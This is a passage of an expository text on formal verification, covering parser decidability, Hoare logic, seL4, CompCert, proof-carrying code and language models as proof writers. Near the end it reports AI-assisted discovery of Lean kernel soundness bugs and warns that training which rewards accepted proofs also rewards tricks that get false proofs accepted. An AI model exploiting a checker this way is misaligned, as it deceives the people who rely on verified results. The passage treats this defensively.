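*Paxos Made EPR* (2017) gives a systematic way to transform a model in ordinary first-order logic until its checks are decidable. It reports the first formal verification of Vertical Paxos, Fast Paxos and Stoppable Paxos. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) notes that putting a protocol into EPR is not always easy, but that checking it afterwards is fully automatic. *Local Reasoning for Parameterized First Order Protocols* (2019) points out that the engineer also has to supply the invariant.

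Ivy thus decides whether a proposed invariant works, but no algorithm can decide safety for every protocol modeled in Ivy, because these models can simulate Turing machines. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) lists several newer tools that search for invariants automatically, including IC3PO, SWISS and DuoAI, but each of them must fail on some safe protocols.

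### Input formats that need a general computer

A program that reads files or network messages has to decide which inputs are valid. The part of the program that does this is its parser. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, argued in 2011 that many attacks work by sending crafted input that causes a computation its designers never expected. They advise designers to choose formats that the weakest possible machine can recognise. Formal language theory sorts formats by the machine they need:

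| Class of format | Machine that recognises it | Example | Can an algorithm decide whether two descriptions define the same format? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Fixed-length packets | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | States and a stack, with one possible move at a time | Nested brackets, as in JSON | Yes |
| General context-free | States and a stack, with guessing | Texts that read the same backwards | No |

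If checking a format's inputs requires a general-purpose computer, there may be no algorithm that always tells valid inputs from invalid ones. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that the checks in software that reads such a format are unlikely to match what its programmers assume, however much they test it. One of their examples is SQL, a database query language that became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries.

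SQL does not quite fit the argument. A Turing-complete language can have a simple grammar, and a computer can quickly decide whether a text is a well-formed query. The query's behavior is undecidable, so the argument works if "valid" means "harmless to run". The proposed remedy makes sense whether "valid" means well-formed or harmless. An application that accepts queries from users should define the small part of SQL it needs and generate a parser from that definition.

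### Two parsers that must agree

Security can depend on different programs reading the same message in the same way. Web browsers use X.509 certificates to confirm that a site belongs to its claimed owner. Sassaman and colleagues describe a certificate that lists www.badguy.com first, then two bank addresses, then a wildcard. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first name. Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for both banks, and Firefox accepted it for every site. If a certificate authority checks only the first name, the owner of badguy.com can obtain a certificate to impersonate a bank.

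Sassaman and colleagues therefore recommend formats for which an algorithm can decide whether two parsers are equivalent. For regular formats the algorithm is simple. It checks every pair of states that the two machines can reach by reading the same input. If one machine has 50 states and the other 40, there are at most 2,000 pairs. If the algorithm finds a pair in which one machine would accept and the other reject, the machines disagree on some input. Otherwise they agree on all inputs.

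This method fails for deterministic context-free formats because the stack can grow without limit, which makes the number of pairs infinite. Whether any algorithm could decide equivalence for these formats remained open for decades, until Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that one exists.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free formats, whether they allow the same texts. The proof starts with a Turing machine M and its input, and writes the record of a halting run as a list of configurations, with every second one backwards. A text fails to be such a record if it starts wrongly, ends wrongly or contains a wrong step. A nondeterministic stack machine can recognise all these failures. To find a wrong step, it guesses the position, stores one configuration on its stack, and compares it with the next while taking it off again. The stack returns symbols in reverse order, so every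 second configuration has to be backwards. The texts that are not halting records of M therefore form a context-free format. This format includes every text if and only if M never halts on its input, so an algorithm that could compare it with the format that allows every text would solve the halting problem.

These results apply to grammars and simple machines. Real parsers are usually written in a general-purpose language such as C, and no algorithm can decide whether any two C programs are equivalent, even if both are supposed to read a regular format. The results help only if developers generate their parsers from a grammar or prove that their code follows one. Equivalence here also means only that two parsers accept the same inputs, which is too weak for certificates. OpenSSL and Firefox both accepted the certificate but read different names from it.

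The X.509 cases show that disagreement between parsers is dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that undecidability causes it. In another case, some software stopped reading a name at a null character, so it read a name ending in badguy.com as www.bank.com. A machine with a few states can detect a null character. Programmers make such mistakes in simple formats as well, and Sassaman and colleagues do not measure how much more often they occur in complex ones. They also blame something unrelated to undecidability, the old internet maxim that software should be liberal in what it accepts. Programs that follow it tolerate different errors, so their parsers can interpret the same input differently.

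### Decidable questions that take too long

A decidable question can still take too long to answer. Comparing two regular parsers was easy because the product of their state counts is only 2,000. Twenty machines with ten states each have up to 10²⁰ joint states, and visiting them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. This growth is called state explosion, and it is the main obstacle for model checkers, tools that explore every reachable state of a system. It is also why the finite memory of real computers helps so little with the halting problem.

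Model checkers reduce the work by describing many states with one formula or by skipping orders of events that lead to the same result. These methods often succeed, but no one knows how to make them always succeed. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that deciding whether all the finite-state machines in a given collection accept some common input is PSPACE-complete, as is the size-change test for termination.

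Even a short description of a format can require a large machine. For example, a regular expression for "texts of 0s and 1s whose 40th symbol from the end is 1" fits on a line or two, but a machine that reads the text once without guessing has to store the last 40 symbols, so it needs 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. Deciding whether two regular expressions define the same format is also PSPACE-complete.

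This also applies to Cedar and Ivy. An SMT solver may take exponential time on some formulas, and although EPR limits the size of counterexamples, there can still be far too many possible ones to check individually. With ten machines, for example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible relations among three machines, such as "between". Solvers usually avoid most of this search, but the only way to find out how often is to measure them on realistic examples.

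### Small additions that make a question undecidable

Engineers model thermostats, engines and other physical controllers as hybrid automata, which have a finite number of modes and some quantities that change continuously. In a timed automaton, the simplest important kind, the quantities are clocks that all run at the same speed. The automaton can reset a clock to zero and compare it with whole numbers. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved in the 1990s that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton ever reaches a given mode. The clocks have infinitely many possible readings, but only finitely many distinctions between them affect the answer. If the largest number in any comparison is 5, it is enough to know the whole part of each clock up to 5, which clocks show an exact whole number, and how the clocks' fractional parts are ordered.

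Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 1995 that the question becomes undecidable if the automaton can pause just one of its clocks, turning that clock into a stopwatch. A stopwatch can double a stored time by running for that length, pausing, and running for the same length again. To halve a time, the automaton guesses a value and checks that doubling it gives the original. It can therefore store a counter with the value n as the time 1/2ⁿ, and add 1 by halving or subtract 1 by doubling. Two unlimited counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

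Cedar's developers have had to reject useful features for similar reasons. *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed letting a policy test whether every item in a set, or at least one, meets a condition. Cedar could evaluate such a test on real data with a simple loop that always ends. In an analysis, however, the set is unknown and has no fixed size, so the formula again needs "for every". The developers accepted the proposal in November 2023 and revised it to fix this problem, but they rejected it in May 2024 because even the revised version could not be analysed.

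Dates and times caused trouble too. When apg and khieta (2024) proposed them, another developer replied that storing the year, month, day and so on separately would require a rule that every date in every set is valid, which needs "for every". Cedar now stores a date and time as a single number of milliseconds. Every number it can store is a valid time, so the formula needs no such rule. Torlak reports that a developer new to Lean took eight days to extend the Lean proofs to the new type and its companion for durations.

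## Kernels and compilers built together with their proofs

Cedar and Ivy keep their questions decidable by leaving out features that operating systems and compilers need, such as general loops and ordinary arithmetic. Engineers write kernels and compilers in general-purpose languages, for which no algorithm can always find a proof. People supply what the algorithms cannot find, and a proof assistant checks it. Much of this work builds on Tony Hoare's 1969 logic.

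### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

In Hoare's logic, the specification of a piece of code consists of a precondition, which must be true before the code runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Whoever calls the code must ensure the precondition holds, and whoever writes it must prove that the postcondition follows.

Binary search is a short program that is easy to get wrong. It looks for a value x in a sorted table by comparing x with the middle entry and discarding the half where x cannot be:

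```
program FIND(table, n, x):
    low = 0, high = n
    while low < high:
        mid = half of (low + high), rounded down
        if table[mid] < x: low = mid + 1
        else: high = mid
    return low
```

The precondition is that the table has n entries in ascending order, in cells 0 to n − 1. The postcondition is that FIND returns a position between 0 and n, with every entry before that position less than x and every entry from that position on at least x. The caller can then check that one cell to find out whether the table contains x.

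Hoare's logic has a rule for each kind of instruction. To prove that a statement is true after "low = mid + 1", one replaces low with mid + 1 in the statement and proves that the result is true beforehand. For a loop, somebody has to supply an invariant, as in the proof of Euclid's algorithm. When the loop ends, the invariant is still true and the loop's test is false. FIND has this invariant:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n
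- every entry before cell low is less than x
- every entry from cell high onwards is at least x

At the start, low is 0 and high is n, so no entries come before low or from high onwards, and the invariant is true. During a pass, low is less than high, so mid, the halfway point rounded down, is at least low and less than high, and the program never reads outside the table. If table[mid] is less than x, so is every earlier entry, because the table is in order, and low can move up to mid + 1. Otherwise every entry from mid onwards is at least x, and high can move down to mid. The invariant stays true in both cases.

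The difference high − low is a ranking function, since each pass raises low or lowers high. When the loop ends, low and high are equal, so the invariant implies the postcondition. Each pass also at least halves the difference, so the loop takes at most 30 passes for a table of a billion entries.

Once someone has written the invariant, a tool can apply Hoare's rules to produce a list of formulas to prove, such as "if low < high, then low ≤ mid < high". No algorithm can decide every formula about whole numbers with addition and multiplication, so for harder programs people have to supply these proofs too.

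### An overflow that an informal proof missed

FIND can still fail on a real computer. Many languages store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Suppose the table has 1.5 billion entries and x is near the end. After the first pass, low is 750,000,001 and high is 1,500,000,000. Their sum does not fit into 32 bits and typically wraps round to about −2.04 billion. The program then tries to read cell number −1.02 billion, approximately half that sum.

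Jon Bentley's well-known programming textbook contained a binary search with this error, along with an argument that the program was correct. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search he had written for Java's standard library had the same error, which nobody had noticed for about nine years.

The proof above treats "+" as ordinary addition. A proof about 32-bit numbers must also show that low + high is at most 2³¹ − 1. Inside the loop, low is less than high and high is at most n, so the invariant guarantees only that the sum is at most 2n − 1. That is small enough if n is at most 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion. The programmer can add this limit to the precondition or compute mid as low plus half of (high − low), which never exceeds high. A proof tool that models 32-bit arithmetic would have required the programmer to make one of these changes before finishing the proof.

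### seL4 from specification to C

A microkernel is an operating-system kernel that contains only the functions that cannot run anywhere else. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) presents a microkernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, with a machine-checked proof that the C code does what its specification requires. Klein and colleagues believed it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The specification uses 32-bit integers and rarely mentions whole numbers of unlimited size, so the proof must account for overflows like the one in FIND.

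The team described the kernel at three levels in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, shows how the levels differ:

- In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing. (A thread is one running sequence of instructions.)
- In the executable specification, it searches the queues from the highest priority to the lowest, takes the first thread that is ready, and picks the idle thread if there is none.
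- The C code does the same with pointers, linked lists and packed bits.

The main theorem is that each level refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the higher level allows. To prove this, the team defined when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the specification. They then showed that whenever two states correspond and the C program takes a step, the specification allows a step after which the states correspond again. Applied step by step, this shows that every run of the C code matches a run that the specification allows.

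Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic could say the code now has exactly the same bugs as the specification, but they answer that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code and much easier to reason about. Their proof also rules out whole classes of error. The kernel never follows a null pointer, and every call to it finishes and returns to the calling program. These results hold even when every program running on the kernel is malicious, because the team modelled user programs as able to make any change to any memory they can reach.

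### A kernel designed for its proof

About 80 percent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved are of the form "this operation preserves this invariant." Every part of the kernel that can touch a data structure has to preserve that structure's invariants, so the team designed the kernel to limit these interactions.

Concurrency multiplies the cases a proof has to cover. Two sequences of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. The 2009 seL4 kernel therefore ran on a single processor core, with interrupts mostly switched off. In a few long operations, it checked for waiting interrupts at chosen points. If it found one, it left the operation, handled the interrupt and started the operation again. Deleting an object could take any amount of time, so the kernel recorded its progress and continued from there. Device drivers, which cause much of the concurrency in other kernels,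 ran outside seL4 as ordinary programs.

The programmers also could not use goto in their C code, call functions through pointers or take the address of a local variable. The last restriction lets the proof treat local variables as separate from the rest of memory, so writes through pointers cannot change them.

The team first built a prototype in Haskell, a functional language. The prototype ran real user programs on a simulated processor, and a tool translated it into the executable specification. The programmers then rewrote the prototype in C by hand, because Haskell's run-time system is much larger than the kernel and would also have needed a proof.

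Even with all these restrictions, some of the invariants are subtle. Programs use seL4's objects through capabilities, which are tokens that name an object and the rights over it. The kernel keeps a family tree that records which capability came from which. Before it reuses a block of memory, it must be certain that nothing still refers to an object there, but searching all of memory would be too slow. Slightly simplified, it relies on three invariants:

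- every object that contains references has a capability to it somewhere in memory
- every capability to an object inside a block descends from the block's own capability
- if object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x

If the block's capability has no descendants, there are no capabilities to objects in the block, so those objects contain no references. Nothing can refer to them either, because they would have to refer back. The kernel can therefore reuse the block after a single pointer comparison. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, many of which depend on each other.

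### The errors the proof found and what it cost

Student projects and work on another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code by the time its proof began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or changes that had not been made everywhere. For example, the code tested for the wrong value when checking whether an interrupt was waiting. Klein and colleagues say that many of these simple slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The proof of the code uncovered no deep flaws in the algorithms, because the team had already found those while proving the design. That earlier stage led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs.

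Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for the seL4 proof itself. The proof has 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years, but this was a forecast by people who already had the experience of proving seL4.

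The kernel's speed suffered little. Sending a message from one program to another took 224 cycles on their test processor, against 206 for hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel. The 224-cycle figure came from optimised code that was not yet part of the verified kernel. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof for a fast message path, along with proofs about security and the compiled binary.

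### Which versions of seL4 have proofs

A proof applies to a particular processor and choice of features. By 2024, 18 of 32 configurations had proofs, according to the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel's development. The table shows their status at the end of August 2026, based on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and newer announcements from Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of the proof work. Correctness means that the C code refines the specification. Integrity means that programs cannot change data without permission, and confidentiality means that they cannot learn information without permission. MCS, or mixed-criticality support, lets the kernel limit how much processor time each program uses.

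| Processor and configuration | Proved | Under way |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality, compiled binary, setting up the initial programs | |
| 32-bit Arm as a host for virtual machines | Correctness | |
| 64-bit Arm | Correctness, integrity (April 2025), confidentiality (August 2026) | Setting up the initial programs |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Fast message path |
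| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Correctness (June 2026) | |
| 64-bit Arm with MCS | | Correctness |
| 32-bit Arm with MCS | Correctness of the design only | Correctness of the C code |
| 64-bit x86 | Correctness, without the fast message path | |
| Several cores | | A separate kernel on each core |

Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, confirmed in March that the kernel's proofs cover only a single core. Lewis (2024) called high-assurance proof for concurrent kernels "very hard" and proposed reaching it in stages. Proofcraft is now verifying a static multikernel, a design in which each core runs its own instance of seL4. Applications gain the speed of several cores, while each kernel still runs one step at a time.

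These distinctions matter to anyone who relies on the kernel. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a bug that let a program with the right capabilities crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm, even in verified configurations. The bug was in code that clears the processor's caches, which the proof assumes is correct. A worse bug, in an unverified x86 configuration, could give an attacker control of the kernel. The release also fixed several problems found during work on the MCS proofs. Release 17.0.0 followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

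### CompCert and the Csmith tests

The 2009 proof also assumed that the GCC compiler translates C correctly. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, showed that this assumption was risky. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

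Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid operations whose results the C standard leaves open. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The testers compile it with several compilers at several optimisation levels and run all the versions. If two checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, so the testers don't need to know the right answer beforehand. About a tenth of the programs seem never to stop, and the testers end them after a time limit. Forcing every program to halt would have restricted its loops and hidden some bugs.

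Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote the CompCert compiler and proved it correct in Coq. CompCert translates a program through a series of intermediate languages. Each verified step has a proof that its output behaves in a way that its input allows, provided the source program has no undefined behaviour. These proofs combine into a theorem about the whole translation, much as seL4's two refinement proofs combine into one.

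Csmith found wrong-code errors in CompCert, but in parts without proofs. For instance, C requires the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x) to be true, since the right-hand side is 0 or 1. CompCert treated both sides as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false. This bug and five similar ones were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source text for the verified steps. Leroy then extended the proof to cover some of that work. Two further bugs produced instructions with numbers too large for their 16-bit fields, because CompCert's model of the processor omitted the limit.

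The testers found bugs in the middle section, where most optimisation takes place, of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after using about six years of processor time, they could find no wrong-code errors anywhere in its development version.

Proof does not fully explain the absence of bugs. Regehr, who was part of the Csmith team, describes CompCert as "lightly optimizing" and its optimizations as less aggressive than those of GCC or Clang, so there are fewer places where bugs can occur. Comparing the parts of CompCert gives stronger evidence that proof helps, because the same developers wrote the verified and unverified parts, and the wrong-code bugs turned up where there was no proof or where the model left something out.

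The seL4 developers kept GCC and, for supported configurations, use a separate tool to prove that GCC's binary matches the C code. The tool has to run again whenever the code changes, but this approach needs no proof about GCC itself and lets the kernel benefit from GCC's stronger optimisation.

### Confining programs that nobody has verified

No one has proved that Linux, with its tens of millions of lines of code, is correct, but a small verified kernel can limit the damage Linux can do. seL4 can run Linux inside a virtual machine, where Linux behaves as if it had a computer to itself but can reach only the memory and communication channels for which the virtual machine holds capabilities.

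LEAKS, the proposed tool for detecting any program that sends out a secret key, cannot exist. But the key's owner can run a suspicious program in a partition with no access to the key. If the kernel enforces that separation, no program in the partition can read the key, whatever it computes and whether or not it halts, though the proofs do not cover leaks through timing. One proof about the kernel thus covers every program that could run there, and nobody has to analyze the programs themselves.

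The separation also blocks programs that would have used the key properly. A mail program needs both the network and the key that signs messages, so blocking its access to either makes it useless. Its designer can instead split it into a small component that holds the key and signs messages, and a large one that handles the network. The designer then has to verify only the small component, including how it decides which signing requests to accept.

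The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on vehicles. Its High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program set out to build software for such systems from scratch, generating much of it from formal specifications. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A red team, a group of professional attackers working for the program, could take over the original quadcopter remotely. After the developers replaced its software, the red team could not break in, even with the source code.

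The helicopter already had a lot of working software, so the developers moved it onto seL4 in stages. They first put existing Linux software into virtual machines and then moved critical functions into separate partitions. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, compares this "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. In one test the red team started with full control of the Linux partition that ran the camera, but failed to break out of it or disturb the flight. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, DARPA invited visitors to attack an seL4-based drone, and Heiser reports that none succeeded.

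A red team tries only some attacks in limited time, so its failure to break in proves much less than a theorem about all programs. But it attacks the entire vehicle, including the hardware and configuration that the theorem assumes to be correct. The camera test is also fairly strong evidence for confinement, because the attackers did not first have to break into Linux.

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not necessarily give someone a verified kernel, and that a system built on a verified kernel does not necessarily isolate its parts. Isolation depends on how the designer divides the system. If the designer gives the camera software a channel to the flight controls, seL4 will correctly let it use that channel.

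### Upkeep, and why so little software is built this way

A proof about a program no longer applies once somebody changes the program. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes to seL4 cost them:

| Change | Effect on the code | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines several existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, Arm page tables and separate address spaces | 37 percent more Haskell code, 12 percent of the old code modified | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
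| Single-use capabilities for replying to a message | Less than 5 percent of the code | About one person-year |

Adding reply capabilities took a lot of proof work because the kernel now created and deleted capabilities while passing messages, which earlier invariants had ruled out. The team had to change some of those invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. The size of a code change is therefore a poor predictor of how much proof it will break.

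New hardware can have the same effect. Barry (2026) explains that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm had to account for virtual processors and floating-point units whose contents can remain in physical registers when the kernel switches programs. The older proof techniques did not cover this. Heiser puts seL4's proofs at well over a million lines by 2026, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines.

Size is a greater obstacle than change. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. He says a conventional kernel is about a thousand times as large as a microkernel. If its specification were also a thousand times as large, verifying it would take 11 million person-years, compared with 11 for seL4. Dividing the work into a thousand independent modules would in theory reduce this to 11,000 person-years, but Heiser calls such savings highly optimistic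 because the modules' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original.

Heiser, one of seL4's creators, argues that its proof cost no more than conventional engineering for the highest levels of assurance. Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for one such level, which would come to $87 million for seL4. But few companies pay for anything like that level of assurance. Most compare the cost of a proof with that of ordinary testing and fixing bugs after release, and by that standard a proof is hard to justify unless many products can share it. Heiser himself thinks only highly reusable software can justify the effort.

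Using a verified kernel also takes skills that few engineers have. seL4 has no file system, network software or device drivers of its own, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". He writes that most successful deployments came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university. This has begun to change. The car maker NIO has used seL4 in production electric cars since 2024, and LionsOS, an open-source system from Heiser's university, provides many of the missing parts. Its driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. Automatic tools may be able to verify components this small, and AI systems that write proofs could further reduce the work.

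Even seL4 has sometimes lacked money for proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a member company's donation paid for the framework of a proof about some 500 C functions, but the Foundation still needed money to finish it. Engineers who needed MCS in the meantime had to use it without a proof.

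## Untrusted proof writers and small proof checkers

People spent years writing seL4's proof, but a computer can recheck every line of it without them. The search for a proof has no time limit, whereas the time needed to check one depends mainly on its length. (A step can also be a calculation, which the checker then has to repeat.)

A proof checker applies the same test to every proof, whether it comes from a careful mathematician, a faulty search program or an attacker. Anyone who wants to run a stranger's software can therefore let the stranger search for the proof, then check it.

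### Proof-carrying code

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied this idea in a system called proof-carrying code. Like the designers of eBPF, Necula and Lee wanted to let users safely run their own programs inside an operating-system kernel, but they required each program's author to supply the proof of safety. Necula developed the method further in a 1997 paper. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using it to control AI systems.

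In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. An entry consists of a tag and, eight bytes later, a data word. Users may read both words of their own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel gives the user's program the address of the tag, a. This program, rewritten here from assembly code, adds 1 to the data word if it is allowed to:

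```
program BUMP(a):
    b = a + 8
    value = memory[a + 8]
    tag = memory[b − 8]
    value = value + 1
    if tag ≠ 0: memory[b] = value
```

Getting BUMP into the kernel takes five steps:

1. **Safety policy.** The kernel's designer publishes the rules for safe code and a precondition. Here the kernel guarantees that a and a + 8 are readable, and that a + 8 is writable if memory[a] is not zero.
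2. **Verification condition.** A tool works backwards from the last instruction and collects everything that must be true for each read and write to be allowed. For BUMP, the precondition must imply that a + 8 and (a + 8) − 8 are readable, and that a + 8 is writable if memory[(a + 8) − 8] is not zero.
3. **Proof.** The author proves this formula. The main thing to show is that (a + 8) − 8 equals a. On a machine whose sums can wrap round, this needs a rule of its own, which applies because a is a valid 64-bit number.
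4. **Check.** The kernel recomputes the verification condition from the machine code it received and checks that the proof proves exactly that formula.
5. **Execution.** If the check succeeds, the kernel runs the code at full speed without testing its memory accesses again.

Because the kernel recomputes the condition, tampering can't get unsafe code accepted. Changing the code usually changes the condition, so the old proof no longer fits, and any altered code that still passes obeys the policy. A digital signature gives weaker protection because it shows only where the code came from, and people can sign unsafe programs. The kernel's owner still has to trust the policy, the tool that computes the condition and the proof checker, which took about five pages of C.

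Necula and Lee's main experiment used four packet filters, programs that decide whether an application wants each incoming network packet. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also allowed only forward jumps, so every filter halts. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. The kernel checked each proof once, when it loaded the filter, and this took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover needed no help, thousands of times as long as checking it.

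They ran the proved filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network. Equivalent filters in the BSD Packet Filter, eBPF's predecessor, took about ten times as long per packet because an interpreter checked their memory accesses as they ran. The proved filters were also about 25 percent faster than filters with memory checks inserted into the machine code. For one filter, the time saved equaled the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the interpreter, and after 28,000 when compared with the inserted checks. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so it would reach either number within half a minute.

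None of the four filters has a loop. Necula and Lee also wrote a proof for a 39-instruction checksum routine that has a loop, but they had to write the loop's invariant by hand. They point out that finding these proofs is undecidable in general, and that a programmer who gets stuck can add a run-time check. If a program checks that an index lies inside the packet just before using it, the proof doesn't have to cover where the index came from.

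### Bugs in proof checkers

Modern proof assistants divide the work in a similar way. Most of Lean, for example, helps users write and find proofs, while a small part called the kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel) checks the finished ones. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that this kernel handles only a very simple language and that trust in a Lean proof depends on it. If a bug in a search tool produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

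A soundness bug in the kernel lets someone prove a false statement. Anyone who can prove one contradiction can use it to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Such bugs are rare, but AI systems have begun to find them. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Lean 4.32.1 fixed a soundness bug in the kernel that someone found with the help of an OpenAI model. Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness issues that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI, and an OpenAI agent had turned one of them into two proofs of a contradiction.

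People trying to write honest proofs seldom run into such a bug. The risk is greater with a model whose training rewards accepted proofs, since that training also rewards any trick that gets a false proof accepted. One defence is to run each proof through a second, independently written checker, because an exploit then works only if both accept the false proof. Checking also takes little compute, so once the developers have fixed a bug, users can easily recheck their old proofs and see which ones fail.

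Even a flawless checker only enforces the rules of a theory, so the theory has to be right too. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* shows that consistency is enough for safety properties, because a consistent theory never proves that an unsafe program is safe. Suppose a theory proves that a program never sends the secret key, but on some input the program does send it. The run up to that point is a finite calculation, so the theory can also prove that the program sends the key, which makes the theory inconsistent.

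A theory can be consistent and still prove that a program halts when it doesn't. If ZF is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZF is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves that SEARCH, the program that looks for a contradiction in ZF, eventually halts, although SEARCH actually runs forever.

### Language models as proof writers

Proof checking suits programs written by large language models, which often produce plausible code that contains mistakes. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They gathered specifications from older benchmarks, programming exercises and software documentation, and used language models to translate many of them between three verification languages. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and was given the checker's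 error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

In Dafny and Verus, the model supplies invariants and hints, and an SMT solver does much of the rest of the proof. Verus programs must also handle fixed-size numbers and overflow. The three sets of tasks are not identical, but *AlgoVeri* (2026) used matching specifications in all three languages and also found Dafny the easiest for models. On the narrower task of adding proof annotations to finished Dafny programs, the best single-model success rate rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent about a year later.

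Most of these tasks require writing a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the harder task of completing whole projects, and lets them edit files and run Lean for up to 90 minutes. The benchmark has 43 Lean projects with 2,705 specifications, adapted from 13 existing verified projects and 30 Python libraries. Models drafted the translations and new specifications, and people reviewed them. To complete a project, an agent had to write all of the project's functions and prove that they meet every specification. GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 projects at a very high reasoning setting but only 2 at its default setting. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Newer models have since appeared, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

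At the higher setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87 percent of the individual specifications. Many of those it missed concern every state a program can reach. For example, one project is a "piggy bank" contract for a blockchain, with 23 specifications. Every agent proved the same 17, which each concern a single call, for instance that only the owner can smash the bank. Every agent failed on the other six, which concern all the states that any series of calls can reach. Proving those six requires an invariant that every call preserves, and proving invariants took up most of the work on seL4.

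Like anyone building software, the agents could also choose which program to write. In five runs, they replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications in those runs, compared with 201 when they had to verify the original code.

There is less evidence about the hardest kinds of systems software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that general coding agents outperform specially built proof systems in Coq, but notes that earlier Coq benchmarks contain almost no concurrent programs. *Vero* also contains hardly any concurrent programs. Researchers have also tried models on seL4's proofs, though *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes one earlier seL4 benchmark as a small selection of relatively easy theorems.

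### When the model writes the specification

In all these tests, the agents received a specification. Programmers usually start from something vaguer, such as a bug report. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, studied 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python software. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 different amounts of help and counted how many of its fixes passed tests that it had not seen:

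| What the model had besides the report and the code | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| A list of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a finished formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. Writing its own specification did not help the model, although it could usually prove that its code met that specification. In a separate test, a panel of AI auditors accepted only 56 percent of the specifications the model wrote. The most common fault, in 42.5 percent of cases, was that the specification covered only some of the behaviour the report required.

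Part of the improvement from a finished specification comes from hindsight, because the agent that prepared the specifications had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests, which nobody has for a new bug. Specifications in structured English raised the pass rate even more, to 97.8 percent, so the formal notation does not explain the gain on this measure.

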